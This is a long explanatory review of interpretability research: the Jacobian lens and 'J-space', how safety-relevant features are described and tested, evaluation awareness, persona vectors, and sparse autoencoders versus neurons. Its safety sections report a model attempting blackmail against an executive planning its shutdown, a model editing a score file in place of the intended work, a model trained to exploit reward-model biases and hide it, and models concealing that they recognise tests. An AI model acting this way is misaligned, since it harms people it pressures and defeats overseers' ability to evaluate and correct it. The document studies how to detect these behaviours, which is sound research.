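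*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on the open model Gemma-3-4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranks "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

### From the lens to J-space

Each row of *W*_U*J*_ℓ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough of these vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of points that a few of the vectors can produce with weights that are never negative:

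$$\mathbf{h}_J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\mathbf{v}_{j}, \qquad c_j \ge 0$$

where the **v**ⱼ are *k* of the J-lens vectors and *k* is usually at most 25. Despite its name, J-space isn't a vector space, since the sum of two such points may need 50 vectors. The point of J-space nearest to an activation is the activation's J-space component, and an algorithm finds it approximately.

To test whether a model uses these directions, the researchers swapped concepts. They put the vectors for two concepts into a matrix *V*, read the activation's two coordinates **c** = *V*⁺**h** (where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse), and exchanged them:

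$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c}\big)$$

If the two directions are the first two axes, (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7). Nothing outside the two directions changes.

### Report, control and unspoken reasoning

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. Swapping it for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect some link with the answer. The tests of control and reasoning are more informative because the concept doesn't appear in the output.

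To test deliberate control, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top readout at several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling it to think about the concept, but more often than giving no instruction.

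One test of unspoken reasoning used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

One alternative explanation is that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. In that case, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer should work at the same layers. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) considered this good evidence against the alternative. He was also persuaded by an example in which Opus 4.5 computed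 (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order.

The researchers also tested whether J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They averaged activations to get a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. They swapped each part separately.

| Part swapped | New item among the top five answers (naming task) | New answer ranked first (two-step questions) |
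|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the naming task and typically 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. This is strong evidence that these directions have a special role in the tasks tested.

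The same representation can also feed different calculations. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the capital, language and continent that Sonnet 4.5 gave. However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer rank first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens.

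Some tasks don't depend on J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Similarly, while the model was wrapping text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the number appeared in J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

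Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text contained the intermediate results.

### Layers and capacity

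Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the J-lens vectors at different layers and found three blocks of layers. On their depth scale of 0 to 100, the readouts before about layer 38 are mostly noise, and those after about layer 92 mainly show the next token. Between these layers, concepts persist across several words and can differ from both the input and the next token.

A test that doesn't use the J-lens supports the first boundary. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

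In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several vectors may describe one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the readout at any point contained only about six of the words it had read across all the middle layers together, and one or two at any single layer. When it read 80 words from one category, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout after the first few words, including words it hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category rather than remember each item.

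J-space directions also have unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. A group of attention heads, 1% of those in the middle layers, copies J-space content between positions. When the researchers injected a concept, the model reported it 54% of the time. Disabling these heads reduced that rate to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it.

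### What the lens showed in safety evaluations

In one evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

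The result suggests that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, though the model still declined in the large majority of runs. Nanda is more cautious about the cause, because removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, which could affect what it does next.

The lens also gave clues to behaviour that the output didn't explain. When Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results, "fake" and "injection" were among the top readouts, so it had apparently detected an attempt to manipulate it. While Opus 4.6 was editing a score file instead of improving the system as it was meant to, the readouts included "manipulation".

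Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated questions such as 17 × 23. They never appeared in the readouts of a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens didn't show them in the trained model. The result is encouraging, but such heavy training on one theme may make that theme easier to find than a goal that arises in ordinary training.

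The researchers also tried to change what J-space contains. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest reflections if someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model's dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked for reflections in those tests. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model, so most of the improvement depended on those directions.

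Gurnee and colleagues don't consider J-space monitoring sufficient for safety. A harmful behaviour that a model has practised often might bypass J-space, as line wrapping does.

### Is J-space a global workspace?

The study takes its main comparison from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain.

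In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and has to compete for a place, which they call ignition. In their first draft, they objected that the study hadn't shown this. The experiment with mixed country names was a response to that objection. They accept that it suggests a system with limited capacity, but they don't think ignition has been fully demonstrated. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. Later layers and newly written tokens may partly make up for the lack of recurrent loops.

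Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in the same collection, separate three claims. They think the evidence is strong for the weakest, that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The second claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens to it. The third and strongest is that the stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules. They are not convinced of the second claim, because the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later outputs, and these directions could have wide influence without sharing a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they don't know what causes a representation to enter J-space.

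All these claims are about function. Philosophers call information "access conscious" if it is available for reasoning and report, and they call subjective experience "phenomenal consciousness". Dehaene and Naccache doubt that there is anything to explain beyond access consciousness. Butlin and colleagues distinguish the two. They consider the study the most significant evidence of its kind so far, but remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

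In one experiment, removing the strongest J-space directions made Claude use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own stream of consciousness and how a person feels on opening an unexpected letter. This shows that J-space helps the model write about experience, whether it attributes that experience to itself or to a person, but gives no reason to think that the model has any.

### Other models and newer lenses

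The J-lens only has vectors for single tokens. It can show "prompt" and "injection" separately, but a person has to recognise that they belong together. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from several different thoughts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to go beyond single tokens. Nanda expects the model's real working memory to include many concepts that no single token names, and regards the J-lens as a useful approximation of it. He recommends using the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, then checking them with other methods.

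Nanda and his collaborators reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the Jacobian. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" often appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences, and steering the model against them seemed to make it worse at working out the context. The researchers call this result preliminary.

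Results on smaller models are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-Lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Using five times as many text sequences made little difference. Both models are much smaller than Claude and may not have a comparable workspace.

*MicroLens* (2026) found that swaps in Gemma-3-4B work only within a narrow range of layers. When the model was asked for the opposite of "undue", swapping "undue" for "rural" made it answer "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the lens couldn't detect either word, and after layer 20, later tokens had already copied the relevant information. The lens detected "comfortable" only after this copying, so no swap worked for that word. A swap may therefore fail simply because the lens detects the concept too late.

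In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) suspected that the J-lens's noise in early layers comes from errors that build up as the calculation works backwards through the model. Their R-lens treats some nonlinear steps, such as the rescaling in each layer, as constant during this calculation. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens.

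The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. In most models, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate step also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions. Early layers therefore contain more readable concepts than the J-lens showed, although finding "Japan" so soon after "sushi" may reflect a simple association rather than a step of reasoning. The advantage also depends on the task, since *U-Space* (2026) used both lenses to study uncertainty and found no advantage in the early layers.

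The J-lens gives every position in its sample equal weight, though some add mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes keeping only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead group similar activations and calculate a separate Jacobian for each group. Their J++ lens combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

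## How is a safety-relevant feature characterised?

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Each word labels a direction in the model's activations, but the label is only part of a full description. Before relying on a feature in a safety evaluation, people need to know what activates it, how it affects the model's output and which later features it connects to. They also need to know which inputs the description holds for and which cases it misses.

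Features that look alike can affect a model's behaviour differently. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green". Both raised the scores of "green" tokens and sat in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change it. The second feature mostly connects to later features for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. When they asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. "Green" fairly describes what activates each feature, but it doesn't show which one the model uses to name the colour of grass.

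### Choosing a unit and describing it

Researchers first choose what to describe. The simplest unit is a neuron. An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

The activation *a*ⱼ depends on the input, while the vector **w**ⱼ is fixed after training. A full description therefore covers both when *a*ⱼ is large and what adding **w**ⱼ does. In many current models *a*ⱼ can also be negative, and then the neuron adds a vector in the opposite direction, so Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately.

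A neuron's output can be coherent even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on mentions of the fourth Gospel's author and also on mentions of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

A second kind of unit is a direction **v**, which researchers calculate by subtracting the average activation on prompts without a property from the average on prompts with it. This vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose the first coordinate represents "this is a test" and the second represents "this is a dramatic situation". If the test prompts are all dramatic and the ordinary ones are not, the averages might be (1, 1) and (0, 0). Then **v** = (1, 1), which mixes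 the two properties. Comparing the test prompts with equally dramatic prompts that aren't tests, whose average is (0, 1), gives **v** = (1, 0), which represents only the test property.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such prompts, because it learns its directions from unlabelled text. Researchers then have to search a large dictionary of features for the safety-relevant ones and work out what each one means.

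A person or a language model usually describes a neuron or an autoencoder feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a short summary. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that forcing a single description on a neuron with several distinct patterns produces a vague generalisation. The strongest passages may also be unrepresentative. Cammarata describes a neuron whose strong activations are on text about the *Titanic* and whose weak ones include text about other voyages and steam engines. His tool classed some of the neuron's activations as unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

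Sometimes the person describing a feature lacks the concept it represents. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who studies entropy without having the concept. They see that it rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, and conclude that it must stand for two unrelated things.

### Testing a description

A description is a hypothesis, so it should predict something its author hasn't seen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, tested automated descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three main ways.

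The first test was *detection*, in which a second language model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was 95% accurate at distinguishing activating passages from random text, but random text makes this fairly easy. If the description is "Colorado", most random passages are obviously unrelated. Passages about Utah or other mountain states would better test whether the description is too broad.

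The second was *simulation*, which asks for the strength of the activation at each token. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started scored neuron descriptions by how well simulated activations matched real ones. Tigges and colleagues instead measured how far simulated activations could repair the model after they had ablated the neuron. If *L* is the model's loss, a score of this kind is

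$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

where *L*_best is the lowest loss that restoring the neuron's activations could achieve. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that is recoverable, a simulation that recovers 0.006 scores 75%. The descriptions recovered 73% of the restorable damage. This is a better test than detection because it weights an error by how much it matters to the model. However, the figure covers only the range of strong activations, so it doesn't show that the descriptions account for weak ones.

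In the third test, a language model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. Some of these texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Success shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the neuron may also respond to things the description omits.

Establishing what a feature does to the output requires an intervention, which none of these tests involves. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

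| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard description was therefore hardly better than guessing. Using downstream features helped, but the ranking was still poor. To find these features, the researchers weighted each connection by how often the two features are active together, because a strong connection has no effect if the features never occur in the same text. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer a feature's effect from the text that activates it.

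### Rare features and false alarms

A description may pass all these tests and still produce mostly false alarms when it is used to detect a rare feature. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the passages that contain the feature and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains the feature, then out of 100,000 passages, 100 contain it and 99,900 don't. The detector correctly flags 95 passages and wrongly flags 999, so under 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct.

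In general, if *p* is the share of passages that contain the feature, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{feature}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If half the test passages contain the feature, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Researchers often build test sets in this proportion, so a detector that looks excellent in a study can, in real use, overwhelm the people checking its alarms with false ones. Scores that measure how well a detector separates two groups, such as the 0.99 for the probes that detected a backdoor, don't depend on *p*, so they can't reveal this problem.

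The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be right. Confirming a rate that low takes more than 3,000 passages without the feature, even if the detector flags none of them. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more real cases.

Another option is to run a second detector on every flagged passage. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so about 90% of the alarms would be correct. But two detectors that use the same activations are unlikely to be independent, since they may well misclassify the same passages.

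Rarity also makes the feature harder to describe. If it occurs in one of every 1,000 passages, collecting 100 natural examples means searching about 100,000 passages. Researchers often write their own examples instead, and the resulting description may fit those better than it fits real cases.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude

The best-studied safety-relevant feature in current models is the representation that a conversation is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, its test results are poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Reading what the model writes can reveal some cases. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. But a model may represent this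 suspicion without writing it down.

To find such representations, Anthropic researchers compared how active sparse autoencoder features were at different stages of training, using transcripts of misalignment tests. Features related to fake or suspicious content and to tests of AI systems were among those that had grown stronger. The researchers also calculated directions from contrasting prompts. They then suppressed these representations while running the tests on the model.

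Suppressing some of the representations made misaligned behaviour more common, while suppressing others had little effect. Anthropic used random features as a control. The mixed results are evidence that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of this effect.

In the later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, removing the lens directions related to testing also worsened the model's behaviour. The model attempted blackmail 13 times in 180 runs, so the underlying rate is probably between 4% and 12%.

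It is harder to show that the suppressed representation is specifically about tests. A direction for "fake" might also contribute to general suspicion, and a less suspicious model might behave worse even if it did not represent whether it was being tested. Suppressing a random direction as a control doesn't rule this out. A better control would suppress suspicion in situations unrelated to evaluation, such as an email from a fraudster, and check whether behaviour changes there too.

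Goel and colleagues show that a different feature can change behaviour in the same blackmail scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation that looked similar when described in the usual ways. One feature's downstream connections suggested that the model was acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Haiku attempt blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. Because more than one representation affects the decision, an increase in blackmail after an intervention is not enough to identify evaluation awareness as the cause.

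Anthropic used another method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone:

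$$\mathbf{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{text} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{h}}$$

Training rewards the pair for making **ĥ** close to **h**. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

This training directly rewards a description only for helping the second copy, not for being true or readable. A fluent sentence such as "the user is probably testing me" therefore needs checking like any other label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. They also found that descriptions became more informative as training continued in Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

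Researchers know which prompts are tests, but they have no independent record of when a model regards a prompt as one. A model can miss a real test or mistake an ordinary request for a test. A probe trained to separate test prompts from ordinary ones learns what distinguishes the prompts, which may not be what the model believes about them. Without an independent record, it is also difficult to estimate how often any of these methods fails to detect that a model has recognised a test but not said so.

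The question has become more pressing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly try to decompose whole models into readable parts. According to Lindsey, it now prioritises monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

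### Persona vectors

The approach used for evaluation awareness also works for character traits, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Vectors*. They studied two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to invent facts.

The procedure starts from a written description of the trait. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions that should bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that don't. The researchers calculated one vector for each layer and chose the layer where steering worked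 best.

Adding a vector made the model show the corresponding trait. The vectors also helped predict traits, since the activation's position along the vector just before an answer began correlated with that answer's trait score at 0.75 to 0.83. Most of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged a trait and prompts that discouraged it. Within one type of prompt the correlation was weaker, so the vectors are better at detecting a clear instruction to be sycophantic than at predicting small differences between ordinary conversations.

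Chen and colleagues also trained the models further on data that strengthened the traits. The change in activations along a trait's vector correlated with the change in that trait at 0.76 to 0.97. As a control, they measured the correlations between each trait and the other traits' vectors, which were 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors are therefore partly specific to their traits, but "evil" and "sycophancy" may overlap considerably, either in the model or in the training data.

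Adding the "evil" vector during further training made the model less evil afterwards. This is probably because the vector already supplies what the training data would otherwise teach, so training changes the weights less in that direction and the model is closer to the original once the vector is removed.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Researchers must name a property in advance to find its direction from contrasting prompts. To find unexpected features, they need a list of units to look through, and they disagree about whether those units should be neurons.

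In the early 2020s, most evidence was against treating individual neurons as interpretable units. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, which superposition could explain. Cammarata recounts that in a 2023 study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable on the most generous measure.

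A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from their mixtures. With learned directions **d**ᵢ of length 1, a typical training objective is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. These features are often much easier to describe than the neurons in those early studies. But the objective rewards a short description of the activation, which isn't always the description the model uses.

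With a larger dictionary, an autoencoder may replace a general feature with several specific ones, such as replacing a feature for code with one for each type of code. This is called *splitting*. No dictionary size is clearly the right one, so the number of features an autoencoder finds is weak evidence of how many the model has.

*Absorption* is worse for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found a feature for words that start with S that was not active on the word "short". Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for the word itself and one for starting with S, each with strength 1. An autoencoder that keeps them separate incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns one direction halfway between them for "short", it needs an activation of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore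 favours the second solution, and the feature for "starts with S" has an exception that its description doesn't mention. A feature that seemed to represent deception could likewise fail to activate on one common type of deception.

The features can also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their starting weights shared 30% of their features. The unshared features aren't necessarily meaningless, but a single run can't give a complete list of the model's features.

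A good score for a feature's description doesn't establish that the model learned the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that automated scores for feature descriptions were similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. Text is highly structured, and some of that structure survives in the activations of a random network, as it did in the sentiment probes on random BERT.

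Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The usual way of reporting the damage hid how serious it was, because the same increase in loss matters much more in a good model than in a poor one. Barez and colleagues also list known problems such as features that never activate or that duplicate each other.

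### The return to neurons

An autoencoder is a second model with its own faults, so researchers had good reason to look at neurons again. Early in 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of grammatical agreement.

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 challenged the original evidence for superposition. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts seems to respond to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model containing that neuron, with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret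 rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of specific cars, but did not combine unrelated things. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reported that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

Clean neurons aren't a general property of neural networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. This is consistent with Cammarata's view that older architectures are messier.

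For language models, the main evidence is the study by Tigges and colleagues. They found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, chosen separately for each input, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relied mostly on the strong activations. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. They identified these roles by tracing which earlier neurons activated a neuron and which later ones used its output, instead of only comparing the texts that activated it. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

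The 2.9% figure depends on what the study counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and the study left it intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss. Dense models, which have no experts, needed a larger share, 21.5% even for the largest Gemma 3 model. That is about 286,000 neurons per token, which is a lot to read even if each one is clear.

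The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

Shone and Dunlap's work at Anthropic supports neurons in a different way, by examining what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts are still spread across neurons, so it usually takes changes to many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. A neuron can also respond to more than one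 kind of input, as the "John" neuron does, so the 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one. Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which could miss concepts that no single token names.

Both groups' results fit Linsefors's view that MLP neurons don't use superposition even if the residual stream does. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. One method for decomposing a model's weights also produced fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

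Critics mostly object to the larger conclusions people have drawn. The news summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting gives three researchers' reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports his objection that it stretches the meaning of "readable". Cammarata has acknowledged that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His 90% figure also depends on which weak activations count and how broadly "one main job" is defined.

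Rare and weak activations may be the important ones for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire by restating the original reason for studying mechanisms, which was that models can behave in unexpected and harmful ways in new situations. A neuron's description may be accurate for the texts in a test set but incomplete for the situation that matters. Tigges and colleagues give a harmless example, a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Anyone who studied it on a small sample of text could easily have missed the second role.

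## Does explaining one target settle the others?

A complete and correct algorithm for a network settles its input-output mapping, because following the steps gives the output for any input. The opposite inference, from the mapping to the internals, fails even for very small networks. Suppose two networks each have one input *x* and two hidden units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first-layer weights are 1 and 2 in both, but the output weights differ:

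$$f_A(x) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad f_B(x) = 1.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.75\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

Both networks output 3*x* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. In network A the hidden units contribute *x* and 2*x* to the output, while in B they contribute 1.5*x* each. A researcher can detect this difference by removing the first hidden unit. When *x* = 2, A then outputs 4 and B outputs 3.

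The hidden activations are *x* and 2*x* in both networks, so a description of the latent space would not distinguish them either. It also would not determine the input-output mapping, because the same activations with output weights of 1 and −0.5 would always give an output of 0.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how much internal access helps to tell two networks apart. They built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that respond identically to every input at a fixed delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which one is running, no matter how many are run. Also recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

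### Same function, different representations

A ReLU network's activations can also change without its function changing. Doubling the weight into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it doubles the unit's activation but leaves its contribution the same. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) uses such changes to argue that hidden activations are a property of a network's particular weights, not of its function. After such a rescaling, none of the eight standard similarity measures that gave a result showed the two versions of the network to be exactly equivalent.

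Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in a two-layer linear network, which computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

so the hidden activations can change from *W*₁*x* to *QW*₁*x* while every output stays the same. In one example the network learned to place items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly but arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

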